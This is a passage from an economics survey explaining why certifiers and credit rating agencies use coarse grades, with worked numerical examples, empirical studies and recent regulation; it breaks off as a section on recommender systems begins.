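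Exact grades would earn the certifier much less. If the fee is P, a seller of quality x who is just willing to apply gets x − P with a grade and x/2 without one, because x/2 is the average quality of the sellers who don't apply. The two are equal when x = 2P, so only sellers with quality above 2P apply. The certifier earns the most by charging 1/4, which the upper half of sellers pay, so its revenue is 1/8 per seller in the market. The empty certificate earns four times as much because it is worth the same to every seller.

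But the empty certificate works only if buyers take its absence as a bad sign. In another equilibrium, buyers ignore the certificate, no seller pays for it, and every product sells for 1/2. Exact grades don't have this weakness, because a seller with quality 1 would always pay 1/4 to sell for 1 instead of 1/2. Ali, Haghpanah, Lin, and Siegel (2023) study a certifier that maximizes the revenue it is sure to earn whichever equilibrium arises. In their model, sellers don't know their own quality before the test and can hide the result afterwards. The certifier's best choice is a noisy test with a continuum of possible scores. The certifier always charges for disclosing the score, though not necessarily for running the test, and secures a significant share of the surplus.

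### Drawing in middling applicants

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a certifier that wants to inform buyers as well as possible, as a non-profit might. It minimises the buyers' loss, which is the expected squared error of their estimate of a seller's quality. The certifier charges no fee, but applying takes time and trouble, which lowers every seller's payoff by the same amount, c. A seller's payoff is the buyers' estimate of her quality, minus c if she applies. If quality is again uniform on 0 to 1 and nobody applies, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

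Suppose c is 0.45. If the certifier reports exact grades, only sellers above 0.9 apply, by the same reasoning as before. Buyers know only that the other sellers' quality is below 0.9, so the loss is 0.9³/12 = 0.0608. If the certifier reports only whether quality is above 0.5, buyers value products that pass at 0.75 and the rest at 0.25. Passing is worth 0.5, more than the cost of applying, so every seller above 0.5 applies and the loss falls to 0.0208.

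A mixed scheme does better still. The certifier reports "pass" for quality between 0.45 and 0.9, and gives an exact grade above 0.9. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honours scheme, since schools treat their graduates in a similar way, naming only the top students. Products that pass average 0.675 and uncertified ones 0.225, so the difference just covers the cost of applying. The three schemes compare as follows at two levels of cost:

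| Cost of applying | Scheme | Who applies | Buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Exact grades | Above 0.9 | 0.0608 |
| 0.45 | Pass/fail at 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.0208 |
| 0.45 | Pass from 0.45 to 0.9, exact above | Above 0.45 | 0.0152 |
| 0.2 | Exact grades | Above 0.4 | 0.0053 |
| 0.2 | Pass/fail at 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.0208 |
| 0.2 | Pass from 0.2 to 0.4, exact above | Above 0.2 | 0.0013 |

When c is 0.2, the honours scheme gives exact grades to the same sellers as exact grading does, so the "pass" grade only adds information about sellers who would otherwise have gone ungraded. A seller of quality 0.3, for example, wouldn't pay 0.2 for an exact grade, because it would raise the buyers' estimate only from 0.2 to 0.3.

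Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never optimal, whatever the distribution of quality, and that the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours. A certifier can improve on exact grades by giving a single "pass" grade to a narrow band of sellers around the lowest quality at which sellers apply. This draws in sellers just below that point, whom buyers had badly underestimated, and reduces the loss from buyers' errors in proportion to the number who join. Sellers just above that point lose their exact grades, but the band is so narrow that buyers' errors about them are tiny.

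The choice between the two schemes depends on how quality is distributed. If excellent sellers are rare, giving them their own grades can make "pass" too unattractive. With a density of 2 − 2q, for example, pass/fail is better once c exceeds about 0.41. If most sellers are good, exact grading can fail. With a density of 2q, nobody applies for an exact grade when c is above 1/3, but pass/fail grading can attract applicants until c reaches 2/3. A certifier that must use one scale for sellers with different reputations may need several letter grades, since a low grade that helps an unknown firm may be worthless to a respected one.

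Sellers bear the cost of making buyers better informed. Buyers' average estimate of quality is 1/2 under every scheme, so certification can't benefit sellers as a group, and they have to pay to apply. When the application cost c is 0.45 and grades are exact, sellers with quality below 0.9 get 0.45, and the rest get between 0.45 and 0.55. Under pass/fail, sellers who pass get 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 and the others get 0.25, so every seller is worse off. Middling sellers apply under pass/fail because buyers now infer lower quality when a seller doesn't. The average cost of applications rises from 0.045 to 0.225 per seller, and the certifier's objective doesn't include this cost.

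### The same pass mark with two aims

Both explanations rely on sellers' fear of going uncertified, but they imply different pass marks. With uniform quality, certified products are worth 1/2 more than uncertified ones on average, wherever the pass mark is. A monopoly certifier can therefore charge 1/2 for any pass mark:

| Pass mark | Share of sellers who pay | Revenue per seller in the market | Buyers' loss |
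|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.375 | 0.0365 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.0208 |

A certifier that wants revenue sets the pass mark as low as it can, while one that wants to inform buyers sets it at 0.5. Both labels are coarse, so the share of sellers who pass is a better clue to a label's purpose than its coarseness.

In Lizzeri's setting, information only redistributes money. Quesada and Peyrache's *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, which extends his model, notes that the intermediary can't increase total surplus when buyers are risk-neutral. Information can affect total surplus if sellers choose their quality, since they have little reason to improve a product that buyers can't tell from a bad one. Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) finds that a certifier then raises efficiency, although quality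 stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. Coarse reports may also help keep a certifier honest. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) observes that sellers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. When certificates have to reward investment in quality, noisy reports can make honest certification more attractive to good producers, and so lead to more investment than full disclosure.

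Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose several certifiers give away "tested" certificates. A rival could offer exact grades for a fee of 0.1, and every seller above 0.2 would switch to it. If all the certifiers give exact grades for free, no rival can profit from a vaguer certificate. Any seller better than the average holder would refuse it, which would lower the average until nobody wanted it. Buyers are better informed but still pay what each product is worth, so sellers keep the full value of their products, including the money the monopolist used to collect.

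In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's setting, competition between certifiers can leave the public less informed. It can drive fees to zero, but applying still takes time. Suppose c is 0.45, the existing certifier has a pass mark of 0.5, and a rival offers exact grades. Sellers with quality above 0.75 would leave for the rival. The remaining passes would average 0.625, only 0.375 more than uncertified products, so a pass would no longer be worth 0.45. Eventually only sellers with quality above 0.9 would apply to either certifier. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a single certifier because, they argue, a certifier that wanted to inform the public wouldn't compete in a way that left the public less informed.

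### Voluntary labels and who pays

A certifier that aims to inform would have no reason to blur its grades if sellers had to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. They also found five mandatory labels, all of which gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the mandatory EnergyGuide label states a large appliance's energy use and expected energy cost, unlike the voluntary Energy Star label.

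Five mandatory labels are a small sample, and a profit-seeking certifier of voluntary labels would choose coarse grades too. But non-profits controlled 209 of the 363 labelling schemes in the underlying database, and for-profit companies only 42, which makes the public-spirited explanation more plausible for these labels. There is some evidence against another explanation, that shoppers find exact numbers confusing. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on EnergyGuide labels with stars. After its own tests, the commission decided that consumers learned most from exact energy costs.

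Who buys the certificate also matters. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certification paid for by sellers and by buyers. If the buyer has to commission the test, she can infer nothing about the product from the lack of a certificate. If the seller commissions it, the lack of a certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide. Middling sellers therefore join an informative scheme to avoid suspicion, but a monopolist certifier can exploit the same motive to sell them a certificate that reveals nothing about quality.

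### When the certifier relies on the seller's word

The certifiers discussed so far could measure quality themselves, but many have to rely on what they are told. *Mediation Markets* (Corrao, 2023) cites evidence that environmental auditors of Indian factories and the compilers of American nursing home ratings depend heavily on reports from the organisations they assess. Bond rating agencies also rely partly on what issuers tell them. Unlike the mediators in earlier sections, Corrao's certifier can charge different fees for different reports. In his model, sellers with better products gain more from a good reputation, so they will pay more for one.

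Let θ be a seller's true quality, again uniform on 0 to 1, and let x be the buyers' estimate of it. Suppose her reputation is worth

2x − x² + 0.8θx

to her. The first two terms mean that each improvement in reputation adds less than the one before, and the last term gives better sellers more to gain. Buyers assume the worst of anyone who doesn't take part, so refusing leaves her with 0.

If the certifier gives everyone the same label, x is 1/2 and the label is worth 0.75 + 0.4θ to a seller of quality θ. The certifier can charge at most 0.75 without losing the weakest sellers, which leaves sellers with 0.20 on average. Alternatively, it can publish each seller's report r and charge 2r − 0.6r². A seller of quality θ is left with 0.8θr − 0.4r², which is highest when r = θ, so every seller reports truthfully and buyers learn the exact quality of every product. On average, the certifier's revenue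 rises to 0.80 and sellers keep 0.13.

A certifier that could check quality would behave differently. It could charge each seller the full value of her reputation without worrying about lies, so it would choose whichever policy made reputations most valuable in total:

| Certifier | What buyers learn | Certifier's revenue | Sellers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on reports | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.20 |
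| Relies on reports | Exact quality | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Can check quality | Nothing | 0.95 | 0 |
| Can check quality | Exact quality | 0.93 | 0 |

The certifier that can check quality tells buyers nothing about it and leaves sellers none of the surplus. The certifier that relies on sellers' reports discloses quality fully, because disclosure lets it charge better sellers more. In this case, sellers keep part of the surplus, called an information rent, because they would otherwise lie about their quality.

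Corrao proves that when quality is uniformly distributed, a monopolist certifier that relies on sellers' reports discloses more than sellers would choose, provided two conditions hold. The rents it has to leave sellers are a concave function of buyers' estimate of quality, and the value of a reputation meets a condition on its shape. Buyers are then at least as well off with the monopolist as with the disclosure sellers would choose.

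Corrao models competition as the contract that is best for sellers. In the example, sellers would choose a free label that revealed nothing, which is worth 0.95 to them on average. Competition therefore reduces disclosure here, whereas in Lizzeri's model it can lead to full disclosure. But Corrao's contract maximises the average payoff over all qualities, while Lizzeri's sellers already know their quality when they choose a certifier. In the example, a seller of quality 1 would get 1.8 from a free certifier that revealed everything and 1.15 from one that revealed nothing, so a rival could attract her with exact grades.

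Sellers often know something about their products, but less than a test could reveal. Celik and Strausz study this case in a market where better information creates value because buyers want more of a better product. In their main example, each seller knows the probability θ that her product is of high quality, with θ uniform on 0 to 1. A seller whom buyers believe to be of type θ earns θ². Lizzeri's single empty certificate would earn the certifier 1/4. The certifier can earn 1/3 by offering that same certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and letting buyers see what each seller paid. If a seller of type θ pays θ², buyers can work out θ from the price. Each seller ends up with 0 at any price, so she is willing to pick the one that reveals her type.

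Buyers thus learn everything that sellers know, without any tests. But the certifier takes the whole gain, so neither buyers nor sellers benefit. Testing every product would raise the total surplus to 1/2. To get every seller to take the test, however, the certifier would have to offer it for free, because a seller who was almost sure that her product was bad would pay almost nothing for it. Celik and Strausz prove more generally that a monopolist can do no better than to reveal everything sellers know and provide too little new information from tests.

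### Selling studies to interest groups

A profit-seeking intermediary can also leave the receiver better informed when the sender has no private facts to report. In *The Design and Price of Influence* (Boleslavsky and Kolb, 2025), a sender pays an intermediary for a study that may sway a receiver. Nobody knows the state in advance, and the sender's only secret is which decision he prefers.

Suppose a government can build solar plants, build nuclear plants or wait. Let p be the probability that nuclear is the right choice, which is 0.3 before any study. Given p, the government gains p − 0.8 from nuclear, 0.2 − p from solar and 0 from waiting, so it waits unless a study moves p to 0.2 or below, or to 0.8 or above. An energy group gets θ if the government builds nuclear plants, 1 − θ if it builds solar plants and 0 if it waits. Only the group knows θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0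 and 1.

A group that designed its own study would choose the one most likely to lead to its favourite decision. The best study for solar supporters either proves that nuclear is right or lowers p to 0.2, just enough for the government to choose solar. The best study for nuclear supporters either proves that nuclear is wrong or raises p to 0.8. The government gains only when a study proves something, and the pro-nuclear study does so much more often. An intermediary that doesn't know θ earns the most by selling both of these and a third, balanced study:

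| Study | Solar | Nuclear | Wait | Price | Government's gain | Buyers of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-solar | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.025 | θ below 1/4 |
| Pro-nuclear | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.125 | θ from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.050 | θ above 3/4 |

The intermediary charges more for the pro-solar study because keen solar supporters will pay for it. A group with θ = 0.4 slightly prefers that study, but not enough to pay the higher price, so it buys the pro-nuclear one. The keenest nuclear supporters won't pay 0.44 for a study that usually leads to solar, so they buy the balanced one.

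The government's average gain is 0.081 with the intermediary, compared with 0.075 if groups designed their own studies. The government gains when mild solar supporters switch to the more informative study, and loses a little less when strong nuclear supporters switch to the balanced one. Boleslavsky and Kolb show only that the receiver may gain in this way. They also find that if the sender designs the study and the intermediary only charges for access to the receiver, the information can get worse and the receiver can lose.

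## Why do credit ratings have so few grades, and do investors gain from it?

A credit rating certifies how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. The borrower, or bond issuer, is the sender, the rating agency is the intermediary, and the investors who might buy the bonds are the receivers. Default risk varies continuously, and an agency could report it about as finely as it measures it. But agencies use only about two dozen grades, according to *Can information imprecision be valuable?* (Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, 2024).

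### How a bond gets its grade

The process usually begins when an issuer asks for a rating, according to a Fitch statement quoted in *Credit Ratings* (2024). According to Ronchetti's *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (2017), the issuer can ask several agencies for a first opinion in confidence, then decide whether to order an official rating from one of them. If it does, it gives that agency more detailed information, and the agency investigates, publishes a grade and collects its fee.

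The fee for a rating is small relative to the amount borrowed. Beatty and colleagues (2019), cited by Biswas and colleagues, put the average fee at $12,450 for S&P, on an average issue of $16 million, and at $15,688 for Moody's and Fitch, on an average issue of $23 million. Both come to 7 or 8 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Before the late 1960s, investors paid for ratings and kept them private. Now that issuers pay, everyone can see the grade, but the agency has a reason to please the company it is grading.

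S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA+, AA and AA− down to D, and Moody's runs from Aaa to C. The letters rank bonds by risk without specifying a particular default rate. Two bonds with the same grade can differ in risk, even when the agency knows which is safer.

### Grades that investors can believe

One explanation is that investors wouldn't believe a finer scale. In *Information reliability and welfare* (Goel and Thakor, 2015), a rating agency cares about both issuers and investors, and nobody can check what it has learned. The agency would like to inflate its ratings a little, but it would rather be accurate than inflate them by much. Coarse grades keep it honest because moving a bond up a whole grade would usually inflate the rating more than the agency wants.

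In a version of the Crawford–Sobel model, credit quality θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and investors' estimate of it is a. The agency loses (a − θ)² when investors are wrong and gains 2ba because issuers like high estimates. The estimate it likes best is therefore θ + b, but it prefers an accurate estimate to one that is more than 2b too high.

If b is 0.02, the agency can use at most five grades that mean different things to investors. From worst to best, they cover 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% of the range. The highest grade is the vaguest, as in the budget example. Investors' expected squared error is 0.0065, compared with 0.0833 without ratings and zero if the agency reported quality exactly and honestly.

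Investors therefore gain from these grades only compared with having no credible rating. They would prefer finer grades if they could trust them, but a regulator couldn't help by ordering the agency to use more letters. The agency would inflate its ratings within the longer scale, and investors would learn to treat several letters as the same. In this simple model, 22 distinct grades require b to be below about 0.001, so an agency with a scale as long as S&P's would have to be almost impartial or have some other reason to be honest.

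Goel and Thakor also show that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser. In the example, this would happen if competing for clients made each agency care more about pleasing them. Doubling b to 0.04 would cut the number of credible grades from five to four and double investors' error to 0.0132.

How issuers pay also affects how coarse ratings are. In Kovbasyuk's *Seller-paid Ratings* (2022), an agency can issue precise ratings when the payment for each one is public. When payments are private, issuers tend to pay too much for high ratings, and the ratings become coarse. Under the best contract for a competitive market with public payments, the agency gives all issuers below some level of quality the same free grade and gives the rest precise ratings at fees that rise with the grade.

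### Grades that make borrowers safer

Biswas and colleagues explain coarse ratings without relying on distrust. In their model, the rating agency can commit to reporting honestly at any level of detail. Coarse grades can still be useful because they lower the interest rate for middling firms, and a firm that owes less has more reason to make its project succeed.

Suppose a project costs 1 and returns 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A good firm succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. An intermediate firm succeeds 40% of the time, or 70% if its managers make an effort that costs them 0.2. Investors can't see whether managers make the effort. A quarter of firms are good, a quarter are intermediate and half are bad. Without ratings, nobody lends, because even if every intermediate firm made the effort, the average project would return only 0.9.

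With exact ratings, a good firm can borrow 1 by promising to repay 1/0.9 = 1.11. Even if investors expected an intermediate firm to make the effort, it would have to promise 1/0.7 = 1.43. It would keep 0.57 if it succeeded, so raising its chance of success by 30 percentage points would be worth 0.17, which is less than the effort costs. Investors foresee that the firm won't make the effort, so they refuse to lend to it.

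Now suppose the agency gives good and intermediate firms the same grade. If both borrow on the same terms and intermediate firms make the effort, 80% of them succeed on average, so each promises 1.25. An intermediate firm now keeps 0.75 if it succeeds, which makes the effort worth 0.225. It makes the effort, and investors were right to lend. Before any rating costs, the payoffs are:

| Ratings | Good firm | Intermediate firm | Both together | Investors' profit |
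|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.675 | 0.325 | 1.00 | 0 |

Coarse grades raise the total by 0.2, but investors get none of it. They compete to lend, so they break even whether ratings are exact, coarse or absent. Good firms lose 0.125 each because they subsidise the intermediate firms.

That subsidy also makes coarse grades hard to sustain. If an exact rating costs a competitive agency less than 0.125 to produce, the agency can attract good firms by offering one, and the intermediate firms lose their funding. Cheaper information can therefore reduce investment. When an exact rating costs 0.05, the market provides exact ratings and each pair of firms gains a total of 0.75. When it costs 0.15, the market provides coarse ratings and the total gain is 1.

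A monopoly agency can charge a good firm 0.8 for an exact rating, or charge good and intermediate firms 0.3 each for a coarse one. The 0.3 fee leaves firms with so much debt that the intermediate ones don't make the effort. The monopolist prefers exact ratings if they cost less than 0.2 to produce, so at a cost of 0.15 it chooses exact ratings and competition makes ratings coarser. If projects are more profitable, competition can make ratings finer instead.

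A regulator could improve on the monopoly by capping its fee at 0.067. The agency would then earn more by selling coarse ratings to both kinds of firm, and intermediate firms would make the effort. But that cap is almost 7% of the loan, about a hundred times what real agencies charge. Biswas and colleagues estimate that actual fees add roughly 1% to the cost of borrowing. They consider this non-trivial at the margin, but have no reliable estimate of how much the effort costs firms. The case for regulating fees is therefore weak in practice, even if the argument about coarse grades is right.

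Their model also predicts that ratings will be more precise in recessions. Suppose effort is so costly that intermediate firms won't make the effort even on the shared terms. Investors lose 0.2 for each intermediate firm they fund and can recover at most 0.8 from each good one, so the agency can keep a shared grade only if there is at least one good firm for every four intermediate ones. There may be enough good firms in a boom but too few in a recession. If there are too few, the agency must identify the good firms to keep any business.

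With only three types of firm, the model explains a single passing grade. In an extension with many types, all of which can reduce their own risk, the agency groups neighbouring types in pairs all along the scale and gives each pair one rating. The safer firm in each pair makes less effort to reduce risk than it would with its own rating, the riskier firm makes more, and total surplus rises.

### Grades that are easier to read or cheaper to run

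Coarse grades could also help when the sender and receiver have identical interests. *Ratings and Cooperative Information Transmission* (Martel, Van Wesep and Van Wesep, 2022) studies this case when the receiver might misinterpret a message. Discrete messages are less precise, but the receiver finds them easier to interpret.

For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and investors misread whatever number the agency reports by 10 points, too high or too low with equal probability. If the agency reports exact scores, an investor who reads 60 can't tell whether the quality is 50 or 70, and the expected squared error is 80. If the agency instead divides the range into five equal grades labeled 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, an investor who reads 65 or 85 knows that the grade is 75. The expected squared error falls to 33, and comes only from the width of the grades.

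Here investors do better than they would with a finer scale. How much better depends on how badly they would misread the finer scale, and professional bond investors, who handle yields to a hundredth of a percent, may not misread it much. Martel and colleagues also show that a distribution of ratings that looks inflated or deflated can be best for both sides, so a surplus of high grades doesn't by itself prove that an agency is favouring issuers.

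A fourth explanation is that extra grades cost money to run. In Li (2026), *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, an issuer can refuse to repay a loan, but a court then seizes her assets. Only she knows what they are worth, so investors don't know how large a debt she would honour. Li finds that all issuers who look alike to investors borrow on the terms that the weakest of them would get. With ratings, each issuer borrows on the terms that the weakest issuer in her grade would get, so a rating helps her only by separating her from weaker issuers.

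In Li's example, an investor who is sure of repayment lends an amount equal to the interest rate, so an offer of 25% attracts a loan of 0.25. If the weakest issuer has assets of 0.3125, she can credibly promise at most 25%. Without ratings, everyone offers 25%, which gives the issuer a payoff of 0.19 and the investor 0.03. If an agency gives a higher grade to issuers with assets of at least 0.56, those issuers can credibly offer 40%, which raises their payoff to 0.24 and the investor's to 0.08. Issuers in the lower grade do no worse than before. Investors would therefore gain from further grades until the lowest issuer in the top grade could credibly offer her preferred rate. In this model, the only benefit of having few grades is that it saves money.

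### What happened when investors got grades, and then finer ones

The first corporate bond ratings allow a comparison with no ratings at all. In 1909 John Moody published a book that sorted most listed American railroad bonds into letter grades. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, point out that no regulation referred to these grades and that public information could largely explain them. Even so, yields rose on bonds that Moody had graded lower than their market prices implied. Bernstein and colleagues also find that ratings reduced bid–ask spreads, the gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, so investors could trade more cheaply. They use an instrumental-variables design, which is meant to separate the effect of being rated from other differences between bonds.

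Lower trading costs don't always make prices more informative. *Security Design with Ratings* (Daley, Green and Vanasco, 2020) considers issuers who can demonstrate the quality of their assets by keeping part of them. Suppose a good pool of loans is worth 100 to investors and a bad one 60, and the issuer values anything she keeps at 90% of its worth to investors. If issuers can sell only a percentage share of a pool, the owner of a good one must sell no more than 13% of it to deter owners of bad pools from imitating her. Investors then know which pools are good, but she has to keep assets she would rather sell.

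Once ratings are informative enough, owners of good pools rely partly on the ratings and keep a smaller share of their pools. Owners of bad pools sometimes do the same, hoping for a lucky rating. The market becomes more liquid, but investors know less in total than when issuers had to prove quality themselves. Daley and colleagues note that nobody seems to have tested this prediction. In their model, investors pay a fair price on average with or without ratings, so the gain again goes to issuers.

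In April 1982, Moody's split each of its five grades from Aa to B into three, so that A became A1, A2 and A3. This raised the number of grades from 9 to 19. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, explain that the event is a useful test of finer grades because Moody's changed all the ratings at once, without warning and without any change in the issuers. An ordinary downgrade, by contrast, often follows bad news that would have moved prices anyway.

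Kliger and Sarig find that when the new grade was better than expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell. The opposite happened when the grade was worse than expected. The total value of the company didn't change. This pattern makes sense if investors learned from the new grades how risky a company was rather than how profitable.

Suppose a company owes 100 and will be worth 120 on average. If it is safe, it will be worth either 110 or 130. Lenders are always repaid in full, so the debt is worth 100 and the shares 20. If it is risky, it will be worth either 80 or 160. The debt is then worth 90 and the shares 30, because shareholders keep the gains while lenders bear part of the losses. Investors who can't tell which it is value the debt at 95 and the shares at 25. A grade that reveals a safe company therefore moves 5 from shareholders to lenders. Kliger and Sarig find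 supporting evidence that better-than-expected grades lowered the volatility implied by option prices.

The new grades made prices more accurate, so later buyers were less likely to overpay for the weaker bonds in a broad grade. But existing investors as a group gained nothing, because shareholders lost whatever lenders gained. Because the study measures how prices reacted before companies had time to change their behaviour, it can't show whether the old, coarser grades had encouraged middling firms to reduce their risks, as Biswas and colleagues' model would suggest.

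Moody's decision to split its nine grades is more informative about the other explanations. If investors could not have believed or understood more than nine grades, the split would not have affected prices. It did, so Moody's had evidently been withholding distinctions that investors could use. That doesn't prove that a scale with a hundred grades would have been equally credible.

### Inflation and shopping

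Coarse ratings are vague but can still be right on average, whereas inflated ratings are too high on average, and investors who take them at face value lose money. Ratings can be inflated even if no agency exaggerates, because issuers can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the best one. This is called ratings shopping.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled in 2009 how ratings become inflated when issuers choose which ones to publish. Suppose each agency's rating is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low. If an issuer sees two ratings and publishes the better one, the published rating is too high three quarters of the time, and on average it is half a notch too high. With three agencies, the average rises to three quarters of a notch. If a bond is so complex that agencies err by two notches, the bias doubles. More competition and more complicated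 securities therefore make rating inflation worse, even though every agency is unbiased.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) add agencies that exaggerate on purpose. An agency that doubts a bond weighs the fee for a good grade against the business it would lose if the bond failed. Suppose the fee is 1 and the future business is worth 8. If doubtful bonds fail 10% of the time, a false grade costs the agency 0.8 on average, so it inflates the grade. If they fail 20% of the time, as they might in a recession, the cost is 1.6 and the agency tells the truth. But if a rival had taken half of the future business, the cost at that 20% failure rate would be 0.8, and the agency would still inflate the grade.

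In both models, the harm falls on investors who trust the grades too much. Investors who understood that issuers shop for ratings would subtract half a notch from a rating chosen as the higher of two. They would be right on average, though they would know less than if they had seen both ratings.

John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) found evidence of inflated ratings in 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. A leading rating agency often made the AAA-rated portion of a deal larger than its own model implied. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA. Deals with larger such adjustments later had worse downgrades.

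Biswas and colleagues take these findings to show that agencies pool intermediate borrowers with good ones in booms and separate them in recessions. The evidence fits rating inflation at least as well. An agency that openly used a broad AAA grade would not need to depart from its published standard, and investors who expected looser ratings would have paid less for the bonds. Bolton and colleagues' model also predicts less reliable ratings in booms, but in their model trusting investors lose.

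The evidence on competition is mixed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative. Neil Doherty and colleagues (2012) found the opposite when S&P began to compete with an established agency in rating insurers. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the profitability of borrowers' projects may explain the difference. The results may also differ because insurers' customers and bond investors use ratings for different purposes, and because a newcomer has to earn a reputation that an established agency already has.

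### When the law depends on the letter

Regulators also came to use grades. From 1930, the Federal Reserve System used ratings to evaluate banks' bond holdings (Jeon and Lovo, 2013). In a 1936 statement, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, restricted banks' purchases of speculative bonds (Moreau, 2007). This made the line between investment grade and speculative grade a legal boundary. On S&P's scale, that line now falls between BBB− and BB+.

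A rule of this kind makes a small difference in risk raise an issuer's borrowing costs sharply. If many investors may hold only investment-grade bonds, an issuer just below the line cannot sell to any of them. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010) separated this effect from that of the information in the grade by studying DBRS, a Canadian agency whose ratings investors could already see before American regulators recognised them in 2003. After recognition, a company's borrowing cost fell by 39 basis points for each notch by which DBRS rated it above other agencies' ratings. Investors had learned nothing new about these companies, but the law now allowed them to use the better grade.

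An agency can therefore sell permission as well as information. Suppose half of all bonds are sound. An honest investment-grade label is worth 1 to an issuer for the information it carries, and regulation adds y. If the agency checks every bond, at a cost of 0.1 each, and labels only the sound ones, it earns an average of (1 + y)/2 − 0.1 per bond. If it labels every bond without checking, investors learn nothing, but it still earns y per bond. It therefore stops checking once y is above 0.8. The label then resembles Lizzeri's certificate marked only "tested", except that issuers need it because of the law, not because buyers would be suspicious of a bond without it.

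Issuers also respond to the boundaries between grades. Kisgen proposed in 2006 that companies consider these boundaries when deciding how much to borrow, and found that those close to a change of grade issued less debt relative to equity than others did. Borrowing less can make a company safer, so the boundaries may benefit investors.

The same incentive can hurt investors when securities are built from pools of loans. Guo, Kou and colleagues (2024) study issuers who know the rating criterion and exploit it when they divide a pool into slices, called tranches. If a grade allows a default probability of up to 1%, an issuer can make a tranche just large enough to reach 1%. Investors who price it like a typical bond of that grade, with a default probability of perhaps 0.5%, pay too much. Guo and colleagues explain that a criterion based on the probability of default encourages issuers to create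 more tranches. Investors could protect themselves by pricing every such tranche as if it were the worst in its grade, as they do in Li's model.

Removing ratings from the law has drawbacks too. Veldkamp and Kurlat (2016) study what happens when issuers no longer have to provide a rating. If an asset has many potential investors, most of them will buy ratings themselves. If it has few, the issuer will want to provide one. If the number is in between, investors hope to learn from prices what others have paid to find out, issuers hope to sell without a rating, and the market provides too little information. In that case, asset prices fall when the requirement ends.

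### The rules in 2025 and 2026

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. The government sued S&P in February 2013, alleging fraud in its ratings of mortgage-related bonds, as White recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the reforms failed and that the big agencies remained hugely influential. Private contracts and investment mandates can still use a rating threshold after a regulator has removed it from its rules.

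American law regulates credit rating agencies mainly through registration, inspection and disclosure. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 requires the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report to Congress each year on registered agencies (SEC, 2025). The SEC must also examine the agencies every year and publish a summary of its main findings. Its staff published the latest report, for 2025, in April 2026 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*). The 2006 Act bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so it can't order agencies to use finer grades.

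The European Union regulates the relationship between agency and issuer more closely. It bars agencies from charging fees that depend on the grade, which rules out the rising fees in Kovbasyuk's contract even if the agency publishes them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the agencies, and in July 2026 it fined Moody's $2.45 million for reporting errors (Hodge, 2026, *ESMA fines Moody’s $2.45M over misreporting errors*).

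To discourage shopping, European law also requires agencies to disclose every issuer that has asked them for an initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not it then buys an official one. In 2009 the SEC proposed a rule that would require issuers to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive, but it had not adopted the rule when Ronchetti wrote in 2017. If investors can see that an issuer consulted three agencies and published one rating, they have reason to suspect that the other two ratings were lower.

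Ronchetti finds, however, that the European rule can increase defaults. In her model, an agency that is unsure of its own judgement wants investors to think it well informed. If preliminary reviews are secret, it can turn away a doubtful project without investors knowing. Once investors can see that a project was reviewed but not rated, they revise their opinion of the agency. The agency then has less reason to be cautious, so it gives more good preliminary ratings. Fewer good projects go unfunded, but defaults rise because investors finance more bad ones.

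## Can consumer ratings and recommender systems help users by telling them less?

Investors can learn whether a bond repays or defaults no matter who bought it, but people learn how good a restaurant, film or new product is only after somebody tries it. Users of review sites and recommender systems therefore produce information as well as receive it. A user who picks whatever looks best today learns nothing about the alternatives, and later users might wish she had tried one. A recommender system can get her to try alternatives by withholding some of its data.

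### Getting someone to go first

In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) study a platform that sees what every earlier user chose and how it turned out. Users arrive one at a time, choose once, and know only what the platform tells them. Each user wants the best result for herself, while the platform's goal is the best average result for everyone.

Suppose a meal at restaurant A is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and a meal at restaurant B anything from 0 to 0.8. Each meal's value is the same for every user and never changes. The first user tries A, since its expected value is 0.5 and B's is 0.4.

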